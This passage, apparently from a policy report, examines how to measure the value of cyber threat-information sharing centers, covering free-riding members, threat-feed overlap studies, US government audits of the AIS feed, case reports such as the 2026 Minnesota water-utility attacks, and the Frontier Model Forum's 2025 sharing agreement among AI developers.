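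Centers would have some trouble producing a fair figure for member contributions. IT-ISAC, the information technology center, lets members share through mailing lists, a chat service, an automated platform, meetings and its own staff. It would have to combine all of these without counting a member's chat message and follow-up email as two contributions. Still, a center could publish the percentage of members that contributed through any channel, broken down by firm size, without identifying anyone.

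### Three reasons for silence

Some silent members have useful information but choose not to share it. Mohaisen and colleagues suggest that the perceived risk of sharing leads some organisations to join a community without contributing enough for others to benefit. To get these members to share, a center has to make sharing safer or penalise withholding, perhaps by letting members share with a smaller group or by cutting off those that never reciprocate.

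Not every center presses its members to contribute. In *Re: Membership in REN-ISAC*, a message to a mailing list for university security staff, Hart (2016) wrote that in a few years as a member he had never felt "expected to contribute in order to receive". He recommended joining, so he evidently found the service worthwhile without that pressure.

Other members have no staff to find or write up anything worth sharing. *Between the meetings*, a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says that people often take part in an ISAC on top of their normal work, so they have little time for it between meetings. A credit union with one technician may never notice that the invoice's software contacted a strange address, and a quota or the threat of expulsion would not help it notice. An intrusion sensor that reports automatically might help, as might a center analyst who phones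 the credit union and writes the report.

In a third group, an analyst has found the address and wants to report it, but the company's lawyers refuse. Hiring another analyst or appealing to reciprocity would not change their answer. It would help more if the lawyers approved a standard report in advance, such as one with web addresses and file fingerprints but no names, so the analyst did not have to ask each time. *Sharing Is Caring* reviewed about a million feeds from MISP and argued that simple cleaning of this kind makes the confidentiality objection weaker than people assume.

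Lawyers may also want firmer legal protection. NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), published the day after the Act first expired, urged the electricity industry to keep sharing through E-ISAC and pointed to the center's own confidentiality protections. Those protections might satisfy a lawyer worried about leaks, but they could not replace the Act's immunity from lawsuits, which had just lapsed.

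Suppose that 60 of a center's 100 members share nothing, 10 because they choose to free-ride, 35 because they lack staff and 15 because their lawyers are cautious. These three groups look the same from outside, so a rule aimed at one will also affect the others. Expelling all 60 would remove 50 members that had not chosen to free-ride.

A better first step would be to ask each silent member to search for one malicious address and say whether it found it. Some would reply that they had no way to search, and others would say their lawyers were reviewing the request. A member that wanted to withhold information could give either excuse, but a center could then offer a sensor or a standard agreement and see who still refused.

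### When silence matters

A high proportion of silent members may do less damage than it appears to. In Luxembourg about a quarter of organisations had ever contributed. Suppose that each bank that receives the forged invoice likewise has a one-in-four chance of reporting it. If n banks receive it, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

For an invoice sent to 20 banks, this is 99.7 percent. Further reports of the same invoice would add little, and the banks that report nothing still pay membership dues.

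Banks that don't report would still delay the warning. If the attacker sends one invoice an hour, on average about three banks will receive it and say nothing before it reaches one that reports. With the three-hour check from the earlier example, the number of banks warned in time would fall from 14 to about 11.

Gillard and colleagues found that the Luxembourg community completed its descriptions of threats faster as more organisations took part. But membership grew at an almost constant rate over the years, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of better software or more experienced analysts.

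A member's failure to report an attack matters more when the attack has few targets. If only four banks receive the invoice, the chance that at least one reports it falls to 68 percent, and with only one target it falls to 25 percent. Members may well need to hear about these attacks most, because other sources are unlikely to describe them.

The calculation also assumes that members who don't report are distributed randomly among the targets. If small firms are both the least likely to report and the easiest to break into, an attacker could target ten credit unions before reaching a bank with enough staff to notice and report the invoice.

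## What measurements of shared threat data show about its value

A credit union that reports the forged invoice tells the other members nothing new if a free public blocklist already includes the web address. Researchers mostly use four measures to assess how much a source of threat data adds. Overlap is the share of indicators that two sources have in common. Timeliness is how soon a source lists a threat. Accuracy is the share of its indicators that are malicious, and coverage is the share of all relevant threats it lists. A list of three malicious addresses could be perfectly accurate but have almost no coverage.

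None of the studies described here measured an ISAC's own data, which members usually may not share with outsiders. They used commercial feeds, public blocklists and two sharing communities that resemble an ISAC in some respects. Commercial licences are just as strict, so for *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), one of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, analysed the data on its premises and gave the rest of the team only the aggregate results. If an ISAC agreed, a researcher could study its warnings in the same way from inside a member bank.

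### Two readings of low overlap

Suppose one list has 10,000 indicators, another has 8,000, and 300 appear on both. Together the lists contain 17,700 distinct indicators (10,000 + 8,000 − 300), and the 300 shared indicators are 1.7 percent of that total.

A firm that already has the longer list would gain 7,700 indicators by adding the shorter one, which has 8,000. But the low overlap could also mean that each source covers only a small part of the threat. If both lists were random samples of the same set of malicious addresses, the shorter list would contain about the same share of the whole set as it does of the longer list, which is 3 percent. The whole set would then be about 267,000 addresses (8,000/0.03), and a firm with both lists would still be missing 93 percent of them.

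Real lists are not random samples. If one comes from banks and the other from hospitals, they may share few entries because different criminals attack the two sectors, which would make the estimate of 267,000 too high. Mistakes also reduce the overlap, because two sources seldom make the same one. If half the entries on each list were harmless but all 300 shared entries were malicious, the calculation would give 5,000 × 4,000/300, or about 67,000. So a firm can't tell from the overlap alone whether the extra entries on a second list are real threats or mistakes.

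A single overlap percentage also doesn't show differences in list size. If a list of 100 indicators lies entirely within a list of 10,000, the two share only 1 percent of their combined indicators, yet the short list adds nothing to the long one. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, therefore calculated the share of each list that was missing from the other, which in this example would be 99 percent of the long list and none of the short one.

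### What threat feeds contain

Li and colleagues collected data every hour from 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints. Most of their results cover December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were free, others came from paid services, and a few came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies shared threat data.

Most addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 73 percent for addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 88 percent for those listed for guessing passwords, and more than 97 percent in the other four categories, which included spam and malicious software. The researchers found much the same pattern in data from 2016 for 43 of the feeds.

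To measure how much the feeds missed, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. There is rarely a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanners from January to March 2018. The nine scanning feeds together listed less than 2 percent of them, and only about 10 percent of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

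The telescope had also recorded 85 percent of the addresses in the feeds, so the feeds were mostly right about the scanners they listed, but they left out nearly all the others. For scanning, at least, this supports the more pessimistic interpretation of low overlap. However, many scanners look for flaws that companies fixed years ago, so missing them does a bank little harm.

Accuracy was harder to test because nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses. Li and colleagues looked for entries that were obviously wrong or would cause trouble if a company blocked them. They found addresses used by popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, in 21 of the 47 feeds. One paid feed of addresses linked to malicious software included nearly 3,500 that belonged to content delivery networks, which serve web pages for many unrelated companies. These made up only 1.6 percent of the addresses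 added to that feed during the study, but a bank that automatically blocked them could have cut its staff off from many legitimate sites.

The researchers also found that 33 feeds listed at least one address that nobody could have reached in the previous week. That usually suggests poor checking, although some spam feeds deliberately list address ranges that criminals own but aren't using yet. Such tests can only set an upper limit on accuracy, since a feed that passes may still contain many less obvious mistakes.

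Most scanning feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days. In the earlier example, the forged invoice reached all 20 banks within a day, so a warning delayed that long would have come too late for almost all of them. This comparison is rough because the telescope shows approximately when scanning began, not when it reached a particular company.

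For file fingerprints, the researchers measured delay against VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through more than 70 antivirus scanners. Three of the feeds typically listed a file on the day someone first uploaded it to VirusTotal. In another feed, a quarter of the entries appeared at least 1,680 days (more than four and a half years) after the first upload. Those entries were still correct, because a malicious file stays malicious, but attackers had probably stopped using many of the files.

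### What expensive data adds

Even paid threat intelligence appears to have limited coverage. Bouwman and colleagues compared indicators that two paid vendors had published from 2013 to 2018 about the same 22 groups of attackers. The overlap averaged 2.8 percent for internet addresses, 4.0 percent for web domains and 2.5 percent for file fingerprints.

This result is harder to dismiss than low overlap between general lists, because both vendors claimed to be tracking the same attackers. The vendors may have seen those attackers target different customers. But a company that bought one vendor's service because it feared a particular group would still have received only part of what was known about that group.

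In a narrower comparison from late 2018, the vendors had 44 indicators in common. These made up 13 percent of one vendor's list and 1.3 percent of the other's, which was about ten times as long. The random-sample calculation implies that the vendor with the longer list was catching about 13 percent of the threats in its field and the other vendor about 1.3 percent. These estimates are rough because the lists had so few indicators in common, but even if the true percentages were three times as high, most of the threats would be missing from both lists.

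When both vendors listed an indicator, the second typically did so more than a month after the first. The researchers also compared the vendors with four free lists and found only 13 indicators in common, eight of which appeared on the free lists first. That is too few to show that free data is faster, but it doesn't support the idea that paid data is faster either. Leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

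The team also interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan in 2019, all of whom worked with paid intelligence. Nine also used information from sharing communities, a category that includes ISACs. A team leader at an oil and gas company said the company's network of peers in the sector "quite often" had information before its paid providers did. An analyst at a bank thought reports from peers were less polished because colleagues at other banks have little time to write them up. One would expect a good ISAC to provide earlier but less polished reports, but these are the impressions of a few people, and nobody recorded when the reports arrived.

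The interviewees worried much more about false alarms than about missed threats. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one paid source had "a negative value" because its alarms wasted analysts' time. A bank analyst tended to ignore a trusted community that emailed constantly but was likely to read another source that wrote twice a year. A center might therefore be more useful if it sent fewer alerts, and the totals that centers publish in their annual reviews may be a poor measure of their value.

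Judging threat data by customers' preferences alone is risky, though, because analysts notice false alarms but may never learn of an attack that no source mentioned. Bouwman and colleagues found that most customers judged sources informally, which makes it easy to overlook the threats those sources missed.

### Data from sharing communities

ThreatExchange was the closest thing to an ISAC in the study by Li and colleagues. Its feed of malicious files was by far the largest of its kind, with 944,257 fingerprints, and over 99.99 percent of them appeared in none of the other feeds. The researchers checked a sample of 80,000 against VirusTotal. Antivirus scanners had flagged 12 percent as malicious, about half were files that no scanner had flagged, and VirusTotal had never received the remaining 37 percent. (The text of the paper gives 37 percent as the share flagged, apparently by mistake,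 since its detailed breakdown gives 12.)

The low overlap may mean that members of the exchange found attacks on social networks, such as malicious browser extensions, that antivirus companies had missed, or that they shared many files that were merely suspicious. Li and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because only about 0.1 percent of the fingerprints matched well-known legitimate software, and a large share of the community's data appeared before VirusTotal or the telescope had recorded it. The question remains open, though, because an obscure harmless program would also be missing from a register of well-known software.

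The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose volunteers published a blocklist of malicious web domains during the pandemic, provides a better test. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that existing abuse-detection services had already identified 58.4 percent of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19.

About three-quarters of the coalition's COVID-19 entries were new, and the researchers reported a low rate of false positives, so most of the new entries were probably real threats. But only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list concerned COVID-19. The rest was general abuse, such as phishing, that other services already dealt with.

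Out of every 10,000 domains on the coalition's list, about 4,160 were new to the existing services. Between 140 and 360 concerned COVID-19, the coalition's speciality, and three-quarters of those, or 105 to 270, would be new. The volunteers were most likely to find something new when they kept to COVID-19, but those domains made up at most about 6 percent of what the coalition added.

An ISAC might expect a similar difference between threats to its own sector and general threats. A warning about a forged invoice from a supplier that only banks use is less likely to duplicate a public blocklist than a warning about the address of a common phishing site. But the coalition was open to volunteers and covered one temporary subject, so its percentages may not apply to a center with paid analysts and vetted members.

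### The Pentagon's claim of 95 percent

The US Defense Department's DCISE is a voluntary program through which 1,300 military contractors exchange threat information with the government and, anonymously, with one another. It does similar work to an ISAC but isn't one, because the Pentagon runs it and membership is free. Its director, Terry Kalka, said in May 2026 that its threat data was 95 percent unique compared with commercial sources, according to Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*. In the article's summary, the figure is "up to" 95 percent.

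The claim is believable but less impressive than it sounds, because a program could reach 95 percent uniqueness without special access to secret information. In four of the six categories that Li and colleagues studied, more than 97 percent of addresses appeared in only one feed, and those feeds included ordinary public blocklists.

The article does not specify which commercial sources DCISE used for the comparison, when it made the comparison, or what kinds of indicators it counted, all of which affect the result. Adding more sources can lower the share of unique indicators but never raise it, and if "up to" means the best month or category, the usual figure is lower. A contractor deciding whether to join would learn more from the share of those unique indicators that proved correct and the share that later turned up on a member's network.

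Kalka said DCISE can analyse members' firewall logs, so it may be able to count how often a unique indicator matched real traffic and how many of those matches were false alarms. Few sharing bodies have both the warnings and the records needed to check them.

### Scoring members by quality

A center could also use measures like these to judge its members. Michael Daniel wrote in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025) that the industry had struggled to find lasting ways to share high-quality information at scale.

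*Beyond Free Riding* proposes replacing a simple count of contributions with four scores. Correctness is the share of a member's reports that match a trusted reference. Relevance gives more weight to threats that other members care about. Utility rewards specific descriptions, such as the name of a family of malicious software instead of just "suspicious". Uniqueness rewards reports that no other member has sent. The center then combines the scores into one measure of quality, Q:

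Q = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × utility + w₄ × uniqueness

The weights (w₁ to w₄) depend on what the center and its members value.

The researchers tried this on antivirus companies, treating each as a member of a sharing community and using the labels the companies had given to about 12,000 malicious files from 2011 to 2013. They weighted the files for relevance, giving 5 to malware used in targeted attacks, 3 to trojans and 1 to programs that flood websites with traffic. Several companies that had labelled a great many files scored close to zero on quality, so a center that only counted reports would have rated some of its least useful members highly. Other companies ranked much higher on quality than on volume.

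But these results depend on weights the researchers chose. A telecommunications center might give the most weight to floods of traffic, and the companies near the bottom could move up.

The correctness test would also handle new threats poorly. When a file has no exact match in the reference, software assigns it to the most similar known family and marks the member wrong if its label differs. A bank that correctly identified a new family would therefore score zero for that report, even though it could be the most valuable report the center received that year. The researchers left uniqueness out of their experiment because they considered it trivial to assess. It is easy to check that nobody else has sent the same report, but much harder to tell whether the member found something new or made a mistake.

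Some members could also game the scores. Correctness is an average, so a bank that sends a single report it is sure of scores 100 percent, while a bank that sends 1,000 reports and gets 900 right scores 90 percent. A center would have to consider volume as well as quality, and even then it would not know whether anyone used the reports.

### Attacks prevented per warning

The most direct measure of value would be the number of attacks that each warning prevents. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues noted that few studies had examined whether threat data reduces attacks. Their method assesses the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of public data, but not how the data affects the defenses that use it.

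The table follows an invented center's warnings for a year and shows who could count each step.

| Step | Number | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings the center sent | 1,000 | The center |
| Later attacks on members that matched a warning | 200 | Members, from their network logs |
| Attacks that members blocked because of the warning | 80 | Members, if they recorded why they blocked each one |
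| Blocked attacks that would otherwise have succeeded | 10 | Nobody directly |

This center prevented one successful attack for every 100 warnings. If it reported all 80 blocked attacks as successes, it would exaggerate its value eightfold, because the members' other defenses would have stopped 70 of them anyway. Accounts of averted attacks seldom show whether other defenses would have stopped them, and they leave out the warnings that achieved nothing.

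No single organisation has the data to fill in the whole table. The center knows what it sent, but only its members know what happened next. They have the usual reasons not to discuss their break-ins, and many don't record the outcomes. One analyst told Bouwman and colleagues that it was possible to count how many security events a paid feed caused and how many were false alarms. Those counts would fill in part of the second row for one company.

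The last row requires a comparison with similar organisations that did not get the warnings. A center could choose at random which members receive a new service first, but serious breaches are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. Suppose 2 percent of organisations suffer a serious breach each year and warnings reduce this to 1.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a one-year trial would need about 21,600 organisations, half of them receiving warnings. Even MS-ISAC had only 18,574 members at its peak, when membership was free. A trial could be smaller if it counted minor incidents, such as infected laptops, but those matter less.

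Members might also object to being in the group that receives warnings late. A bank that was breached while its center deliberately held back a warning would have a legitimate complaint and might sue.

A cheaper method would use old records. Li and colleagues suggest that a company record all the traffic on its network, identify the security incidents in it and check how well a feed would have covered them. A bank could do this with a center's past warnings, counting only those that arrived before the attack. If it had 40 incidents and the center had warned of six in time, the warnings could have prevented at most six. This would give the bank an upper limit without leaving anyone unprotected, although it would miss any incident its staff had failed to detect.

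Attackers' reactions complicate both methods. A senior director at CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, has argued that attackers detected on one machine must scrap all their infrastructure. If so, a good warning could make criminals abandon a web address before they used it against a second bank, and no other member's logs would show a match. But if they sent the same invoice from a new address an hour later, the warning would have made them change one detail without preventing anything.

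## What government audits and case reports show

Government auditors can demand records that most researchers never see, such as those showing how many organisations connect to a federal data feed and how much each one sends. They have mostly used this access to check whether agencies share threat information as the law requires. Case reports come closer to showing whether a warning prevented harm, but the people who write them usually want sharing to look worthwhile.

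### Old complaints about official warnings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2010, GAO surveyed 56 private-sector respondents about the threat information they got from the government. Of these, 98 percent expected it to be timely and specific enough to act on, but only 27 percent said it was. Three of six industry representatives later told GAO that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shared threat information too slowly, according to Nextgov's *DHS is Too Slow to Share Cyber Threat Info, Companies Say* (2017). One of the three still called the department's information very credible and said it helped security managers argue for upgrades.

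GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, including E-ISAC and MS-ISAC. Nine of the agencies exchanged information through ISACs. Of the 21 organisations, 13 complained about a lack of money and staff, 13 about limits on sharing classified or sensitive material, and 10 about delays.

Nine federal agencies said that companies volunteered too little information, but none of the outside bodies named this as a problem. The outside bodies were more likely than the agencies to complain that they could not act on the information they received.

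Some warnings took weeks or months. In March 2022, the FBI warned of phishing emails, disguised as invoices, that criminals had sent to election officials the previous October. Health officials told GAO that CISA and the FBI could take weeks to alert them to an incident in their own sector. Transportation Security Administration officials had classified reports showing that attackers had targeted transport companies, but they had difficulty finding out which ones and couldn't warn them without the names.

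Government agencies, not ISACs, were responsible for these failures. But an ISAC that depends on an agency for a warning can't send it to members until the agency shares it.

### A federal feed that relied on a few partners

The most detailed public figures concern Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA created in 2016 to exchange indicators between computers. Unlike an ISAC, AIS is a government feed that serves every sector, and its participants, which include some ISACs, do not govern it. It is still a useful comparison because auditors have published its participation figures for each year.

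The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The indicator totals also include defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
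| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

AIS lost half its participants in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 it lost only 15 more participants, but the number of indicators fell by 92 percent, almost entirely because one federal partner that had shared about nine million indicators stopped sharing.

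According to The Record, the inspector general partly blamed the loss of participants on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supplied data. CISA began developing one in September 2024. The lack of a recruitment plan could explain slow growth, but it does not explain well why half the participants left in one year.

Technical changes may have contributed to the later losses. CISA retired the old version of AIS in May 2023, and the number of participants fell from 135 to 88 that year. Officials also said security vendors supported the newer technical standards inconsistently, so some organisations may have struggled to move to the new version.

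The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent in the federal collection, or about 4.4 million in each. The yearly total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of the company's indicators twice. Without the company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million in 2023. Many organisations may have produced the data, but AIS would lose all of it if the company left.

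The 2020 peak is also uncertain. CISA said the number of indicators rose by more than 162 percent that year, but auditors could not validate the figure (DHS OIG, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). Federal and private participants told the auditors that most indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended improving the information's quality after reviewing information sharing in 2017 and 2018.

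For the 2025 review, auditors asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Only ten replied, none of them federal agencies, and they called the service useful and effective. Those ten may have liked it more than the others did.

AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $11 per indicator in 2023 and $1.20 in 2024. The cost per indicator fell mainly because one company joined. A low cost per indicator is weak evidence of value if nobody can use the indicators.

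CISA officials told the auditors that participants minded the number of indicators less than the difficulty of finding the ones relevant to their sector. An ISAC had made much the same complaint to GAO. This supports having a separate center for each sector, although it shows only what participants wanted and not whether such centers protected them.

CISA ended one related service, which shared classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies. The service shared 2,315 indicators in 2023 and none in 2024. CISA had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted", and the word "assumed" suggests that it had not measured those successes.

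### Counting products

Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) found the Treasury's sharing in 2023 and 2024 adequate. The auditors examined four early-warning notices and 118 other products, such as circulars and lists of indicators. They confirmed that none contained personal data and that the Treasury had followed its procedures. Checking for personal data is sensible because a leak of customers' details could make a bank unwilling to share. But these checks don't show whether banks read the products or whether the sharing stopped any attacks.

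GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the 2015 Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. Its evidence included new procedures, sharing tools and estimates of how many indicators passed through AIS. It also claimed that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. That claim is too strong, because FS-ISAC had been operating since 1999.

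In its 2023 report, GAO asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, to measure the results of its plans for improving information sharing. The office agreed that it needed measures but objected to the recommendation, saying that nobody had validated such measures for information sharing and that developing them would probably take years. GAO replied that the office could count the alerts resulting from incident reports and survey users about the effect on their security.

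The office was right that this is difficult. GAO's first suggestion, a count of alerts, has the same weakness as the totals in the centers' annual reviews. The proposed survey would be better, especially if respondents had to name a specific attack and the log entry that showed it. GAO still lists the recommendation as open, although officials said in December 2024 that they were working on measures for the plan's 2026 edition.

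### The success stories

*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Success Stories* (Turetsky, Nussbaum and Tatar, 2020) summarises cases in which organisations said that shared information had helped them avoid harm. The full paper is *The Successes of Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. The researchers gathered the cases from centers and their members through a conference and interviews, and kept the organisations anonymous. The table describes four of the cases.

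| Sector | What someone noticed | What the center did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | A large retailer found new remote-access malware and traced it to a phishing email | Identified as many as 30 targeted retailers | At least three retailers found the malware and avoided harm |
| Finance | A company saw an address that the government had linked to a foreign hacking group many months before | Asked the government whether the group still used the address, without naming the company | The company learned that the group was targeting a senior executive and protected that person |
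| Users of streaming video devices | A federal source reported that the devices were contacting a country in Eastern Europe | Worked with the manufacturer to correct the problem | The center secured its members |
| Aviation | A center outside the sector received a tip about suspicious activity | Investigated and helped to alert the sector | The center uncovered a broad malware campaign |

The retail case is weaker evidence for ISACs than it appears. The three retailers avoided harm because the first retailer contacted them directly, outside the center. The center's research may have helped many of the other targets, but the summary does not give the number that received it before the malware reached them.

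The finance case is better evidence. The company wanted to stay anonymous, so it needed someone else to ask the government. A public blocklist could have shown that the address was once malicious, but not that the group was still using it. But the account does not cover what the attackers would have achieved without the center's help.

Turetsky and colleagues wanted to give executives better evidence of the benefits of joining, because the costs were easier to see. The successes they found show that sharing sometimes works, but not how often. They argue that finding successes across the economy shows that they are "neither isolated nor rare". This doesn't follow, because a researcher could collect ten stories from 200 organisations of which 5 percent had a success to report, or from 20 of which half did.

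A collection of failures would have the opposite bias. Its editor could easily find ten warnings that arrived late, but those ten would not show that most warnings arrive late.

### Banks and power companies

The attacks on American banks in 2012 and 2013 show that early warning does not always prevent disruption. The attackers flooded banks' websites with traffic so that customers could not log in. A group announced the campaign online on 18 September 2012, and FS-ISAC raised its threat level to high the next day. The group behind the announcement then named some of the following week's targets, but customers of those banks still had trouble reaching their accounts. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks.

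The attackers had already given those banks lead time, but the banks still needed enough capacity to absorb the traffic or a good way to filter it. A center could help with filtering by passing on the first victim's description of the traffic, so the next bank could block it sooner. However, shorter outages later in the campaign would not prove that this had worked, because banks were also buying more protection and the attackers were changing their methods.

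GAO's figures for the energy sector show who takes part in information sharing but not which attacks it stopped. E-ISAC manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which looks for malicious activity on the systems of participating energy companies. Analysts at a government laboratory support the program. A sensor at one utility could reveal an attack that the utility's staff had missed, and E-ISAC could then warn other participants.

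In June 2022, only 68 of the more than 3,000 eligible electricity, oil and natural gas companies, or about 2 percent, took part in the program. They could have served a much larger share of customers if they were mostly large utilities. A representative of one energy organization told GAO that smaller companies lacked the money to use such methods effectively. To credit the program with preventing a blackout, an investigator would need to see the alert, the utility's response and evidence that the attackers could otherwise have cut the power.

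### Water utilities in summer 2026

The water attacks have a clearer timeline. On 22 July 2026, US agencies expanded a warning that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. The attackers looked for internet-connected controllers. In some cases they altered what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026).

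Four days later, attackers began hitting the control systems of more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water. Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but ran them by hand. Local media reported the attacks on 27 July, a day before the state's technology agency confirmed them, according to *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’ at more than 30 local water systems* (Vicens, 2026).

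The FBI said on 30 July that at least seven states had recently suffered attacks similar to those in Minnesota, according to SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. If some of those attacks came before Minnesota's, faster sharing between states might have helped, but the FBI did not name the states, so the order is unclear.

Accounts of the damage also differ. SC Media mentioned reports of boil-water notices. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reported that officials in the four affected cities it named said their drinking water was safe. It also reported attacks on nine systems in Michigan. It credited manual operation, not a warning, with keeping most of the utilities running.

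The federal warning seems to have identified the right threat at nearly the right time. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quoted researchers at the security company Tenable who suspected that the Iranian-linked group CyberAv3ngers was responsible. State and federal officials had not publicly connected the Minnesota attacks to the campaign described in the warning. In September, Starks reported that President Trump had disputed Iran's responsibility and that Tom Dobbins of WaterISAC trusted CISA's judgment more than the president's.

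Four days may have been too short for utilities to respond in any case. The warning came out on a Wednesday and the attacks began that Sunday, which left two full working days. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that a utility could need days or weeks to find every exposed device, rebuild remote access and check its controllers. Tenable noted that small utilities typically have no staff dedicated to control system security.

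WaterISAC's effect depends on what it added to the federal warning. For example, it might have told members which models to disconnect first, or phoned those with exposed controllers. Judging this would require its alerts from that week and a record of which utilities opened and acted on them. Dobbins said the center had a partnership with the National Rural Water Association to serve 20,000 of the smallest utilities, so it had a way to reach towns like Braham, though this would help only if somebody there could change the equipment.

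The list of victims can't settle the question either, because a utility that read the warning on Wednesday and disconnected its controller on Thursday would probably not be among the 30. Suppose that 50 Minnesota utilities had exposed controllers and warnings led 15 of them to disconnect in time. The public would hear only about the 35 that the attackers hit, and the warnings would look useless even though they had protected almost a third of the possible victims. Investigators could check by asking every water utility in the state what it had connected to the internet on 22 July and what it had changed by 26 July.

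### What the carriers' center did not reveal

The Salt Typhoon attack on nine telecommunications providers is a harder case for defenders of sector centers. IT Brew reported that people had called it the largest telecommunications attack in US history. Comm-ISAC operated inside CISA throughout. But Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that CISA analysts had first seen the same intruders on federal networks, before they understood how large the campaign was.

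One explanation is that the carriers noticed nothing. A center can only circulate what someone has seen, so even members who shared everything could have missed a careful spy. In that case, the remedy is better detection, perhaps through sensors or joint searches, rather than more sharing.

Another explanation is that several carriers noticed small signs but did not share them. Clancy of T-Mobile described carriers doing this, though not specifically with Salt Typhoon. The carriers' old logs could help distinguish between the two explanations. If the same traces appear in several companies' alerts from before the discovery, the center missed a chance to connect them.

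Either way, the failure shows that having a center, even one with the largest companies as members, is poor evidence that a sector would notice a patient attacker. Comm-ISAC may still have been useful, because a center that misses one intrusion may stop others.

### Can rare successes justify a cheap center?

Defenders of sharing can reply that a center needs only a few successes to pay for itself. Suppose a center costs $12 million a year, about as much as AIS. If a serious breach costs a member $5 million, the center would break even by preventing an average of 2.4 breaches a year. If a sector-wide disaster would cost $1.2 billion, preventing one every 100 years would be enough.

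This is a reasonable argument for keeping a center whose benefits nobody can measure, especially in banking or electricity, where one failure can spread. It also means that five years without a documented success is only weak evidence against a center. A center that stopped one disaster every hundred years would have a 95 percent chance of stopping none in any given five-year period.

But the same argument would also justify any cheap scheme that someone says might prevent a disaster. A center that prevented one disaster every thousand years would recover only a tenth of its costs, and a few years of records could not distinguish it from one that prevented disasters more often. Supporters of a center still have to explain how a warning would arrive in time and what members would do with it.

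The budget also leaves out the cost of members' time. If 1,000 members each spend two hours a week on the center's alerts, at $75 an hour, that adds $7.8 million a year. The center would then have to prevent about four breaches a year instead of two or three.

The money could also pay to secure equipment directly. If disconnecting a small utility's exposed controllers and setting up safer remote access cost $10,000, $12 million would pay for 1,200 utilities. That work might help a town like Braham more than another warning would. But a large bank that has already secured its equipment would probably gain more from hearing what attackers are trying at other banks.

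## What frontier AI developers share with one another so far

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are more like the large bank than a town like Braham. They can afford security teams, but they can't see attacks on their rivals. Several of them exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The forum works somewhat like an ISAC, but it has six members, compared with over 5,000 in FS-ISAC, and it covers the misuse of AI models as well as attacks on them.

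### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about risks particular to frontier AI. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, did not name the signatories, but the forum has since listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

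A single agreement through the forum saves a good deal of legal work. Without it, six companies would need 15 separate contracts, one for each pair, and a seventh company would need six more. Even so, the forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year defining what firms could share and arranging legal protection for it.

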